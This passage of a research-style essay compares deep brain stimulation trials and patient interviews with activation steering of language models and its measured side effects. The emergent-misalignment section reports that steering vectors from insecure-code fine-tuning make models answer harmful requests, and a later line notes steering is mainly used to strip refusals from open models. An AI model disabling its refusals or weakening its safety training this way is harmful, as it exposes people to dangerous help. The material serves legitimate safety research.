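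## Trials and interviews with long-term implant patients

People with DBS implants know that a device is sending current into their brains, and they live with the effects for years. Both they and their families can say whether they still seem like the same person. Randomised trials can also detect side effects that neither patients nor families have noticed.

### Better movement, fewer words

*Neuropsychological outcomes from constant current deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Tröster, Jankovic and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial in which surgeons implanted electrodes in 136 patients. The electrodes targeted the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. Doctors switched on the stimulators in 101 patients after a week and left them off in the other 35 for three months. Both groups had the operation, so a difference between them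 should come from the current rather than the surgery.

Stimulation helped patients move. In the trial's main results, published in 2012, Michael Okun and colleagues reported how many hours a day patients moved well without the involuntary movements that Parkinson's drugs can cause. After three months, this time had increased by about 4.3 hours with stimulation and 1.8 hours without it.

Speech got worse. Verbal fluency tests ask people to say as many words as they can that start with a given letter or belong to a given category, or to switch between categories. The average score is 10, with a standard deviation of 3.

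| Measure | Stimulator on: before, after 3 months | Stimulator off: before, after 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Letter fluency | 10.6, 9.1 | 10.5, 9.6 |
| Category fluency | 10.6, 8.7 | 10.2, 8.8 |
| Switching fluency | 10.4, 9.2 | 11.4, 9.5 |
| Depression (lower is better) | 66.1, 57.4 | 69.3, 66.2 |
| Disinhibition (lower is better) | 56.6, 55.6 | 60.4, 60.3 |

Fluency fell in both groups, so inserting the electrodes probably did much of the damage. Tröster and colleagues think the current added to it, because letter fluency fell significantly only in the stimulated group. This argument is weak because the stimulated group was almost three times as large, which makes a given drop easier to detect, and a direct comparison found no reliable difference between the groups. Atkinson-Clement, Leimbach and Jahanshahi (2019), in *Subthalamic Nucleus Stimulation Does Not Have Any Acute Effects on Verbal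 Fluency*, tested 31 patients with the stimulator on and off and found no difference in fluency. However, Schoenwald, Bahners and colleagues (2025), in *Antero‐Lateral Subthalamic Nucleus Theta Stimulation Improves Verbal Fluency in Parkinson's Disease*, found that much slower pulses improved it, so the current can affect fluency at other settings.

Adding a steering vector to a model involves no surgery, so this side effect has no obvious counterpart in steering. Trials like this one, in which the control group also had electrodes, are therefore more useful than other DBS trials for predicting the side effects of steering.

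Mood improved more with stimulation than without. The surgery can't explain that difference, although being able to move again might cheer anyone up.

Disinhibition, or acting without restraint, hardly changed on average in either group. The average may hide two opposite effects in the stimulated group. *I Miss Being Me* (Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues, 2017) reports that about 17% of Parkinson's patients who take drugs called dopamine agonists develop compulsive behaviour such as gambling or shopping. Stimulated patients in the trial reduced their medication more than the others. The lower doses could have made them less impulsive while the stimulation made them more impulsive.

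### Hasty choices

Michael Frank and colleagues found such an effect of the current in 2007. Their patients first learned by trial and error how often each of several symbols was the right choice, then chose between new pairs of them. Some pairs were easy, such as a symbol that was usually right and one that was usually wrong. Others involved more conflict, such as two symbols that were both usually right. People normally take longer to choose when there is more conflict, and so did the patients with their stimulators off. With the current on, they chose faster on the high-conflict pairs than on the easy ones.

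Frank's explanation is that the subthalamic nucleus acts as a brake. When the cortex is preparing two competing responses, it excites the nucleus, which then holds back all responses until one of them has a clear lead. The current interferes with this signal. In a simplified version of the theory, evidence for a choice builds up at a rate v, and the person responds when it reaches a threshold a:

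decision time = a / v

Suppose evidence builds up at 2 units a second and the usual threshold is 1, so a decision takes half a second. If conflict raises the threshold to 1.6, the decision takes 0.8 seconds. Without the brake, the threshold stays at 1, and the patient answers after half a second with less evidence and a higher chance of a mistake.

Medication, by contrast, made patients worse at learning from bad outcomes but didn't make them rush. "Impulsive" can therefore describe at least two separate problems, and a patient who decides a fraction of a second too soon is unlikely to notice either. The most similar result in a model is that Mythos Preview acted more hastily when Anthropic steered it with "peaceful" and "relaxed" vectors, but nobody has shown that these vectors lower anything like Frank's threshold.

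### Depression with and without a control group

Trials in depression show how misleading results can be when everyone knows who is getting the treatment. Crowell, Riva-Posse and colleagues followed 28 patients for four to eight years in *Long-Term Outcomes of Subcallosal Cingulate Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* (2019). The patients had electrodes in white matter near the front of the cingulate cortex, and on average had already tried 13 medications without success. In every year from the second to the eighth, at least half of those still in the study had depression scores at least 50% below their starting scores, and at least 30% were in remission.

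These patients knew that they were receiving stimulation. They also saw a psychiatrist every week for 32 weeks, and *Closing the Loop on Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* points out that nobody knows how much of the benefit came from such attentive care. But depression this severe seldom goes away by itself. Crowell's team cites a study in which similar patients received the usual treatments for two years and only 4% had a lasting remission.

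The BROADEN trial tested the same target with a control group. *Subcallosal cingulate deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (Holtzheimer et al., 2017) reports that 60 patients received stimulation for six months while another 30 had implants that stayed off. Neither the patients nor the people rating their symptoms knew who was in which group. Symptoms fell by at least 40% in 12 of the 60 stimulated patients (20%) and 5 of the 30 controls (17%). The trial was planned for 201 patients but ended early because success looked unlikely.

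The difference of 3 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −13 to +20, so a modest benefit is still possible, but the team had hoped for a difference of more than 21 points. Results were similar at another target, the ventral capsule and ventral striatum. *Neuromodulation for treatment-resistant depression* reports that 53% of patients there responded within a year when everyone knew they were being stimulated, but a later randomised trial failed.

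Defenders of DBS have several explanations for BROADEN's result. Its patients had been depressed for longer than those in earlier studies. Doctors started with a weaker current than Crowell's team did, and could not change the settings after ten weeks. Six months may also have been too short, since about half of the patients were responding after two years. These explanations are plausible, but people proposed them after seeing the result, and the trial no longer had a control group at two years.

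Dying batteries provide some evidence that the treatment works. The batteries in Crowell's study lasted 16.5 months on average, and some patients gradually got worse as theirs ran down, then recovered in the weeks after a replacement. If they didn't know the battery was low, they were in effect in a blind trial, but the team did not study this systematically. Two patients who deliberately put off a replacement, and so knew about the battery, also got worse and then recovered.

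A trial at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai included a planned withdrawal of stimulation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers*. The 26 patients had electrodes in regions involved in fear and reward, and doctors spent at least six months adjusting each patient's settings. By the last follow-up, 13 patients had responded, nine of whom were in remission. In a separate phase, patients had two weeks of real stimulation and two weeks of sham stimulation, without knowing which was which. Depression scores were about 10 points better with the real stimulation.

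This is stronger evidence than any number of successes without a control group. But it shows that patients do worse when doctors turn off a current they are used to, which doesn't quite show that they are better off than if they had never had the implant. Some patients may also have guessed when the current was off.

### Searching for a usable range of current

Doctors have to find a current strong enough to help but too weak to cause serious side effects. *Dosing of Electrical Parameters in Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Intractable Depression* describes how Ramasubbu and colleagues did this in four depressed patients. They kept the frequency and pulse length fixed and slowly raised the voltage at each contact, noting where the patient's mood first improved and where side effects began. They chose the contact where mood improved at the lowest voltage and side effects began at the highest.

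Suppose one contact improves a patient's mood at 2 volts and causes anxiety at 6, while another improves it at 3 and causes anxiety at 4. The first has a usable range of 4 volts, and the second has a range of 1 volt. The wider range is safer because the effect of a given voltage can drift over time.

Ramasubbu's team next tried different frequencies and then different pulse lengths, in random order and without telling the patients. Long pulses deliver more charge, which can damage tissue. The charge per pulse for each unit of electrode surface is

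charge density = (V / R) × t / A

where V is the voltage, R the resistance, t the pulse length and A the area of the contact. With a typical resistance of 1,000 ohms and an area of 0.06 square centimetres, a pulse of 5 volts lasting 450 millionths of a second delivers 37.5 microcoulombs per square centimetre. The team's limit was 30. At 3 volts the figure is 22.5, and the team did reduce the voltage to 3 for the longer pulses.

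This search works best when the effect is immediate, as it often is with tremor. Depression can take weeks to lift, so a doctor may not know whether the current is too weak or just needs more time to work. BROADEN used a fixed rule. Patients started at 4 milliamperes, and if their symptoms had not improved by at least 10% since the previous assessment, doctors raised the current to 6 and later to 8. They could then add a second contact. If a change caused intolerable side effects, they reversed it.

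A setting that suits one patient may harm another. Fleeting and colleagues describe work by Michael Fox's team on electrodes connected to a circuit important for memory. Stimulating that circuit was associated with worse thinking in patients with Parkinson's disease and better thinking in patients with Alzheimer's disease. Researchers who find a usable steering range for one model should expect to repeat the search for another.

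### Current only when the patient needs it

Most implants deliver the same current all day. A closed-loop device records brain activity and stimulates only when it detects a particular pattern. Closed-loop stimulation is a little like clamping a feature in a language model, where the size of the change depends on the model's current activations.

Katherine Scangos and colleagues treated a woman with severe depression in this way in 2021. *The Targets of Deep Brain Stimulation in the Treatment of Treatment‐Resistant Depression* explains that they first implanted temporary electrodes at several sites to find out where stimulation helped her and which activity accompanied her symptoms. Stimulation worked best in the right ventral capsule and ventral striatum, and the warning sign was fast activity in her amygdala. Her permanent implant responded to this activity with bursts of current lasting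 a few seconds. She improved quickly and was in remission within months.

One patient who knew she was being treated can't show whether the same bursts at random moments would have worked as well. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* (2025) describes a trial that should help, because it compares closed-loop stimulation with intermittent stimulation on a fixed schedule, and patients don't know which they are getting. There is already some evidence from Parkinson's disease. Fleeting and colleagues report that, in a double-blind comparison, five patients fell less often when their implants adjusted the current with each swing of the leg than when stimulation was constant.

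The most recent result in depression sounds much better than the earlier ones. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients...* (2026) describes a closed-loop system called DeepAxtiv. All six patients responded within one to eight weeks, and five went into remission. If the true remission rate were 35%, as in the Shanghai trial, five or more remissions among six patients would happen only about 2% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But there was no control group, and the team has not published a paper. After BROADEN, these results justify a larger trial but not much more.

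### Restored or estranged

Interviews can show what it is like to live with an implant, which rating scales can't. In 2006 Michael Schüpbach and colleagues published interviews with 29 Parkinson's patients from before surgery and 18 to 24 months after it. The paper's title includes the question "a distressed mind in a repaired body?" The patients moved much better, but many had trouble in their marriages or at work, and many said they no longer felt like themselves.

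Gilbert and colleagues interviewed 17 Australians with Parkinson's disease one to six years after implant surgery. Eight described feeling somewhat estranged from themselves, though the feeling usually came and went. The worst affected was a woman who had developed mania and attempted suicide. "I can't be the real me anymore," she said. When she was asked whether the implant felt like part of her, she replied, "I hate it. I wish I could pull it out!"

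More of the patients felt restored, but feeling restored could be unsettling too. One man said of his implant, "It's allowed me to be what I am," but he also had uncontrollable fits of emotion and felt he had lost his true self. A 54-year-old woman felt 15 years younger and so strong that she tried to move a pool table. She ruptured a disc in her back, spent two months in a wheelchair, and blamed the implant.

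Doctors turned up another woman's stimulator, and that same day she set off on foot to join her husband, who was several days' walk away. "I wasn't me, and I knew I wasn't me," she recalled, adding that she could do nothing about it. She said that her drugs, by contrast, had affected her gradually, without her noticing. Her case is a clear example of someone disowning a wish while acting on it. She probably recognised the influence because it started suddenly, was out of character and had an obvious cause. A gradual change would have been harder to recognise.

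Gilbert's team also looked at how patients had regarded their disease. Four of the 17 had not found it intrusive, and none of them felt estranged, compared with eight of the other 13. The team calls this a strong correlation, but chance alone would put none of the eight estranged patients in the group of four about 5% of the time. A link is still plausible, because someone who has been ill for ten years may have more to readjust to when the illness recedes, regardless of any direct effect of the stimulation.

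Sanneke de Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had DBS for obsessive-compulsive disorder. From the patients' descriptions, the team concluded that they had not only lost symptoms but also experienced a different way of being in the world. In the 2017 paper on whether DBS changes personality, which draws on these interviews, some patients said they had become more themselves. This statement is harder to interpret than a Parkinson's patient's improvement in walking, because a person who has had obsessions since adolescence may have no earlier healthy self to compare with. "More myself" may therefore mean closer to the person they had wanted to be.

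Relatives sometimes see changes that patients miss. One of Gilbert's patients said he didn't feel different at all, but that other people had told him he was. The children of the woman with mania said they did not recognise her, because she was so impulsive and kept changing her mind. But relatives aren't neutral either. A husband who has cared for his wife for years may dislike her new independence and call it a change of personality. Gilbert and colleagues did not interview families, so they had only the patients' accounts of what relatives had said.

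### Is the current to blame?

Gilbert and colleagues think that other writers have exaggerated the danger DBS poses to personality. Many philosophers' arguments rest on a few dramatic cases and assume that DBS must have caused any change that follows it. But patients also undergo brain surgery, change their medication and age with a disease that can itself alter personality. Even the sudden loss of symptoms can cause trouble, as when a patient takes on far too much.

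The randomised trial supports them to some extent, since average disinhibition didn't change. But an average can stay the same while a few people change a great deal, and philosophers worry about those few. In some cases the current is clearly responsible. Gilbert's team cites a patient whose episode of hypomania, a milder form of mania, seemed to end when doctors turned off the stimulation. Bejjani's patient, whose despair came and went with the current, is an even better example. DBS can therefore change how someone feels and acts, though it often doesn't, and we can't determine from interviews after the operation how often it causes such changes.

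The effect of an intervention is easier to isolate in a model than in a patient. A researcher can run the same model on the same conversation with and without a steering vector, with no surgery, ageing or change of medication to confound the comparison.

### Whose approval counts?

Matthis Synofzik and Thomas Schlaepfer proposed in 2008 that the ethical question is whether a personality change caused by DBS is good or bad from the patient's own perspective, not whether DBS alters personality at all. But the stimulation may also alter the perspective from which the patient judges the change.

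*On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) retells a case that Albert Leentjens and colleagues published in 2004. A man's stimulator relieved his severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic, and doctors admitted him to a psychiatric hospital because he could no longer make decisions competently. With the device off, he was competent again but badly disabled physically. The doctors asked him in that state what he wanted, and he chose to have the device on and spend his life in the hospital.

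His doctors were sensible not to rely on what he said while manic. But he wasn't in a neutral state when he made his choice either, because he was suffering from the symptoms that the current would relieve. Someone could reasonably respect his decision and still doubt that it settled which of the two conditions was better for him.

A less extreme case started a debate about how happy a patient may ask to be. In 2012 Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins described a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety who became happier as the stimulation voltage increased. After his neurologist had found a setting that gave him a normal mood, he asked for a slightly higher voltage to be happier over the next few weeks, but the neurologist refused.

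There is a good argument for giving him the stronger current. He was competent, he knew what it felt like, and nobody thinks people should be no happier than average. But too much stimulation can cause mania, and the doctor's job was to treat an illness. The current might also have caused his request. The woman who stimulated herself all day and begged her relatives to take the device away shows that wanting more stimulation doesn't always mean more would be good. Still, it would be unfair to dismiss every request for more current, since patients who ask for less are also under its influence.

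Meier and D'Sa suggest asking patients about important medical decisions twice, once with the stimulator on and once with it off. In their imagined example, a woman's stimulator improves her movement but lowers her mood. She understands her options equally well both times, but she rejects a difficult operation that might cure her cancer when the stimulator is on and feels able to face the surgery when it is off.

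Meier and D'Sa consider five ways to handle a disagreement of this kind. The doctor could follow the choice the patient makes in her usual state, her latest choice, or her earliest one. The doctor could instead record her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other, or look for a treatment she would accept in both. They don't say which is best. Showing her the recorded reasons gives her the most to think about, but she still has to judge them with the device either on or off, so she can't decide from a neutral state.

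In the Shanghai trial, slow "theta" activity near the electrode fell with real stimulation and was higher when depression was worse. However, the correlation was only 0.42, and it was with depression ratings that rely heavily on what patients say, so the signal isn't a fully independent check on their reports. It could help a doctor notice a relapse, but the doctor couldn't use it to judge whether a patient is right to like her new state.

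The same problem would arise if developers asked a steered model whether it approved of being steered. Sofroniew and colleagues found that adding a "blissful" vector made activities more attractive to Claude, so the vector could also make it approve of the steering. Researchers could compare the steered and unsteered models' answers more cleanly than doctors can with patients, because the model would not remember one run during the other. But they would still need a reason to trust one answer over the other.

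### Consent and the off switch

Patients consent before the operation, when no current has yet influenced them, which gives them some protection that doesn't depend on approval given under stimulation. Meier and D'Sa argue that doctors should warn them at that point that DBS may affect their later decisions, and should remind them before any further treatment. A doctor can recommend testing a decision with the device off, but can't insist on it if the patient is competent. The test itself may be dangerous for someone whose implant treats a psychiatric illness, because it could bring back severe distress.

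Many patients can also switch the device off themselves, or adjust it within limits the doctor sets. The limits protect people like the woman who could not stop stimulating herself. Some patients simply let the battery run out, as the two in Crowell's study did. They went back to stimulation after living without it, which is more convincing than if they had only said they liked it.

Switching off the stimulator does not undo everything. Meier and D'Sa note that the main effects can take up to a few hours to wear off, that the electrodes leave scars, and that years of stimulation might cause lasting changes. Prada (2026), in *A Brain 'Pacemaker' Could Be in Your Future If You Have This Common Condition*, describes some evidence for such changes from an experiment at Mount Sinai, in which DBS appeared to increase the insulation around nerve fibres in monkeys' mood circuits. These changes may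 be part of how the treatment works, but they would mean that a patient who withdraws consent after several years can't simply return to the brain she had before.

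## Measurements of the side effects of steering

Removing a steering vector leaves no lasting change in the model, but while the vector is active it can change much more than the behaviour it was built to change. Goyal and Daumé propose checking whether the model keeps its general abilities, whether related behaviours stay the same, and whether they also stay the same on unfamiliar prompts. Their test case is steering a model to stop refusing harmless requests, which should not also make the model less fluent or more willing to help with dangerous requests.

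### Effects on other behaviours

The largest set of measurements comes from *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* by Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026). They listed 67 behaviours, such as showing initiative, being thorough and detecting harmful intent, and built a vector for each by subtracting average activations. They then steered three fairly small models: Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 12 billion, and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion.

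A vector counted as valid only if steering with it moved the score for its own behaviour in the intended direction. Of the 67 vectors, 52, 52 and 47 were valid in the three models respectively. For each vector, the team looked for the widest range of positive and negative strengths at which the model still wrote properly. A strength was too high if the text became repetitive or if its perplexity (a measure of how poorly the unsteered model predicts it) rose by more than 20%.

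Within that range, the team tried five strengths on 96 prompts, from "Book me a flight" to requests on the border of harmful. Another model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The team then fitted a straight line relating each score to the steering strength:

side effect = slope of the line × width of the range

If the score for conciseness falls by 5 points per unit of steering strength, and the strength ranges from −0.05 to 0.05, the side effect is −5 × 0.1 = −0.5 points. Steering in only one direction from zero would produce about half of that.

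Steering one behaviour significantly changed an average of 22 to 33 others, depending on the model. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. The side effects therefore depend on what a vector represents and not just on the disturbance it causes. They also vary widely between vectors. In the smallest model, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed nine.

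These numbers overstate how many separate side effects steering has, because many of them occur together. A single pattern, running from full explanations to terse answers, accounts for about 64% of the variation. A model that explains more will usually also give more examples and show more initiative. But removing this pattern still left roughly half of the significant effects, and differences in length explained at most 19% of the effects.

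### Predicting side effects before steering

Comparing the steering vectors for two behaviours is quicker than measuring side effects directly, but may be less reliable. Cosine similarity measures how closely the vectors' directions match, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same). If the vectors are similar, steering towards one behaviour might be expected to increase the other.

Side effects often depend on which of two vectors is used for steering, but the similarity between the vectors does not. Steering towards thoroughness made the smallest model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18% to 26% of the pairs where both effects were significant, the effects had opposite signs. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Similarity to the refusal vector, a common safety check, did not predict which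 vectors would affect refusal. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) also found only a weak correlation (0.29) between similarity and side effects in four models.

Ong and colleagues instead estimate what happens to a vector on its way through the network. They use one to two thousand ordinary, unsteered answers from each model to train a probe for each behaviour, which reads its score from the activations at a later layer. They also fit a map that predicts the activations at that layer from those at the injection layer. The forecast is then, up to a constant,

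predicted side effect = (Wv) · r

where v is the steering vector, W is the map and r is the probe. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results.

In the earlier example, steering with the cheerfulness vector (2, −1, 0) raised a later layer's formality reading, the sum of the first two numbers, by 1. This assumed that the vector reached the later layer unchanged. If the layers in between tripled the second number, the vector would arrive as (2, −3, 0) and the reading would fall by 1. Steering towards cheerfulness would then make the text less formal.

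The team checked the 10% of cases where the forecast predicted the strongest effects. The forecast got the direction of these effects right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It predicted their size less accurately. Some behaviours are easy to disturb whatever the vector, and a list of these behaviours identified the biggest side effects better than the forecast did. However, researchers can only make such a list by steering the model many times.

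Even the forecast's strongest predictions are wrong about the direction about a quarter of the time. The forecast could help a developer decide what to test first, but it can't replace the tests. The measurements have a weakness too, because they rely on a model's judgement. When one of the researchers rated answers for 15 important behaviours, the ratings agreed with the model's closely enough to meet the team's standard on only four.

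### Harmful answers from a vector about code

Some side effects are more serious than a change of style. Researchers have found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as computer code with security flaws, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect they call emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a steering vector can cause the same effect.

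They fine-tuned a model by training it further on examples of insecure code. They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 coding requests, subtracted the original's average activations from the fine-tuned model's, and added the difference to the original's activations. They then gave the models harmful requests on many subjects. They counted an answer as misaligned only if a judge model rated it harmful and scored its coherence above 50 out of 100. The table shows results for four of the six models on StrongREJECT, one of the two standard sets of requests.

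| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 20% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2% | 22% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 1% | 20% |

Steering produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning in all six models, even though the vector came from the fine-tuning. Part of the reason may be the steering strength of 3, which adds three times the average difference at each of several layers and so exaggerates the change that the training made.

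The vector's content mattered, because vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code did not cause a comparable increase. But "misalignment" may be too strong a word. Both test sets consist of direct requests for harmful help, so the results mainly show that the model stopped refusing. They don't show that it would volunteer harmful advice in an ordinary conversation, the behavior that made emergent misalignment surprising in fine-tuned models. Other studies that Cao and colleagues cite also found that steering can weaken safety training, sometimes with vectors built for harmless purposes.

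### The same vector can help or backfire

In 2024 Daniel Tan and colleagues reported that a vector that works on average can have no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. Some behaviours hardly responded to steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) investigated why, using Llama 2 7B and 36 sets of questions with two possible answers. Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% for some behaviours to 50% for others.

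An average can hide questions on which steering lowers the log-odds of the intended answer. If steering raises the log-odds by 3 on two questions and lowers them by 1.5 on a third, the average is still a rise of 1.5.

Braun found two warning signs in the examples used to build a vector. One is that the examples give different directions. Suppose two pairs of texts give differences of (2, 2, 0) and (2, −2, 0). Their average is (2, 0, 0), which matches neither direction. Two pairs that both gave (2, 0, 0) would produce the same vector, but it would match both of them. Vectors built from examples with more similar directions had larger effects and backfired less often.

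The other warning sign is overlap between the two sets of activations. Braun measured each activation's position along the steering vector and calculated

d′ = distance between the two averages / typical spread within each set

If the averages for examples of the behaviour and examples of its opposite are 6 units apart and the spread is 2, d′ is 3 and the two sets hardly overlap. If the spread is 6, d′ is only 1, and many examples of one look like examples of the other. Steering was less reliable when d′ was low.

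Both checks take little effort because a researcher can make them before steering anything. But improving the first measure, how closely the examples agree, doesn't necessarily improve the vector. Braun tried seven ways of writing the example prompts, and adding explicit instructions made the examples agree much more closely. The resulting vectors were no more reliable overall, and mostly the same behaviours remained hard to steer. Braun concludes that the model doesn't represent those behaviours along a single straight direction. If so, the remedy may be a different kind of steering, perhaps along a curve, rather than better examples.

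### Strength against ability

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to find a usable range of steering strengths. The team steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20, and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The model kept most of its accuracy between −5 and 5. Accuracy fell sharply outside that range, and the model could become unusable at the extremes.

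Staying within the range did not prevent side effects. Increasing a feature for discussions of gender bias raised the model's score for gender bias by 10% and its score for age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion changed answers about immigration more than a feature for concerns about immigration did. But two features for neutrality and multiple perspectives reduced bias in all nine categories tested, with little loss of accuracy.

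All 29 features had the same usable range, but later work suggests that this was peculiar to the model or the method. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, found that steering worked up to a strength of about 2 in Llama 3 8B and about 6 in Llama 3 70B. Their coherence scores support their conclusion that larger models resist damage better, but at a strength of 2 the larger model lost about 8% of its MMLU score and the smaller one lost nothing. Whether larger models are more resistant may therefore depend on what researchers count as damage. But in the earlier test with the owl vector, the larger Gemma models became incoherent first.

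In Cao and colleagues' results for Qwen3.5-27B, stronger steering at first produced more answers that were both harmful and coherent, then fewer as coherence fell. At a strength of 1, the average coherence score was 94 out of 100, but only 0.3% of answers were both harmful and coherent. That share rose to 37% at 2.5, then fell to 13% at 3 and to zero at 5. (It was 23% at a strength of 3 in the main experiment, so other settings must have differed.) At a strength of 5, average coherence was 4 and only four of the 313 answers were coherent enough to count, so the rate of zero reflects incoherence rather than safety, as in the blackmail tests.

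A good overall score can also hide side effects. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against stereotypes worked as intended in models that had only been through initial training, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotypes, which the overall score did not show.

Raj steered seven behaviours up and down in four models. In each case, he looked for the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering accuracy on any of three standard tests by more than a fixed amount. He then tested the same settings on new questions. A setting passed if it still changed the behaviour and kept the accuracy loss within the limit.

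| Allowed loss of accuracy | Combinations with a usable strength (of 56) | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 | 43 |

The effect on behaviour carried over almost perfectly to the new questions, so most failures came from lost accuracy. Raj required strong statistical evidence that a setting stayed within the allowed loss, and some settings may have failed the 1-point limit only because the tests were too small to provide that evidence. Even so, a developer who could accept almost no loss would have had to leave most of these behaviours unsteered.

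A larger problem is that the budget limits losses only in the abilities covered by the tests Raj used to choose the steering strengths. Those tests did not include school mathematics problems, and with the 3-point settings, accuracy on these problems fell by 10 points on average, more than three times the budget. Each model answered only 64 of them, so the figures for individual settings are rough.

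Multiple-choice results also predicted the effects on longer answers poorly. When the models wrote freely, steering towards sycophancy increased it and steering away reduced it. For hallucination, the invention of facts, a judge model scored unsteered answers 1.86 on a scale from 0 to 4. Steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised the score to about 2.08.

### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

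Whether these side effects are acceptable depends partly on the alternatives. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, using up to 500 concepts. The table gives results for five of the methods on the smaller model. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the question and how fluent it was.

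| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning a small added part (LoRA) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Steering that imitates a prompt (A-PSR) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference between averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The simple difference between averages, which most experiments on emotion and introspection used, had a third of the prompt's effect and did much more damage. A-PSR, the method from *Steer Like the LLM* that varies the steering strength from token to token, had the largest effect of the five methods but made answers less relevant. The figures for fine-tuning the whole model are less certain because they come from only 13 concepts.

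Yang and colleagues combined eleven measures of damage, including mathematics, social bias and resistance to misuse, giving each equal weight. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt without doing more damage overall. The result also held for more than 99.8% of a million random weightings.

The steering usually still worked on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, but it did more harm. For the vector computed as a difference between averages, the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61. A developer who tested a vector only in English would miss much of the damage.

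*Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) found an even larger side effect when steering Llama 8B with features. Steering towards an "educational" style reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU from 66% to 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing on questions with four options. Combining the features with a prompt raised accuracy to 51%, well below the score with a prompt alone.

Prompting does better in these comparisons partly because the tasks suit it. It's easy to tell a model to mention a concept or sound educational, but some other properties are harder to put into words. Steering also lets a developer adjust the strength smoothly and produce stronger effects. More selective methods may reduce the damage. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering Qwen3.6-27B uniformly made its answers less coherent as strength increased, while two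 more targeted versions disturbed its activations less. But if a prompt can produce the behaviour, there is currently little reason to accept the side effects of a steering vector.

### Comparison with deep brain stimulation

Doctors who adjust a brain implant also have to look for a usable range of settings, and side effects occur for a similar reason. Current that relieves stiffness can also make a patient's choices hasty, because the subthalamic nucleus is involved in both movement and decisions. In a model, the later layers that respond to a steering vector for one behaviour also influence other behaviours.

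Results vary from case to case with both methods. Stimulating a memory circuit had contrasting results in patients with different diseases, Parkinson's and Alzheimer's, whereas Braun's vectors could help on one question and backfire on the next in the same model. The human equivalent would be a stimulation setting that helped a patient with one sentence and hindered her with another. Doctors who average scores over a whole test could easily miss such an effect.

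Developers can test steering much more extensively than doctors can test brain stimulation. Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 steered answers from each model, and no patient could go through anything similar. Researchers can also try dangerous steering strengths on a copy of the model that no one is using. But tests detect only the damage that researchers think to look for, as the mathematics scores showed. A patient or her husband may notice a problem that no doctor asked about, whereas a steered model often doesn't mention the vector even when it changes the answer.

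Stopping is also easier with a model, because its weights are unchanged and a new conversation starts without the vector. Within the same conversation, however, the text the model wrote while steered remains, including any mistakes. Berg and Kaiser's experiment with the two zones showed that the stored intermediate results for that text can also carry the vector's influence. To remove the influence completely, a developer has to discard both the text and the stored results, and undo anything the model did outside the conversation, such as changing a file.

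## Steering in practice as a tool for control and alignment

### Golden Gate Claude

For 24 hours in May 2024, anyone could talk to a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic had just published research identifying millions of features in the model, including one that became active when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge or saw a picture of it. Anthropic made the steered version by turning this feature up. In Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model advises a user with $10 to spend it on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and writes a love story about a car that can't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) reports that the model's first suggestion for naming a pet pelican was "Golden Gate".

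Steering also changed how the model described itself. When users asked what it imagined it looked like, it was likely to answer that it looked like the bridge. This is ownership in the narrow sense that applies to models, because the model described the feature's effect as a fact about itself. Anthropic's examples don't include the model explaining why it kept returning to the bridge, so they don't show whether it noticed anything odd.

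Anthropic called the method "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The team knew exactly which feature it had amplified, but the effects spread to the model's financial advice, fiction and description of itself. Similarly, Penfield could place an electrode precisely without knowing what the patient would report.

Few products have used steering since. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, Goedecke explains that large developers can train a model to behave as they want, while most users can't access its activations and can get most of the same effects with a prompt. The main exception is removing refusals from openly available models, which a prompt often can't do.

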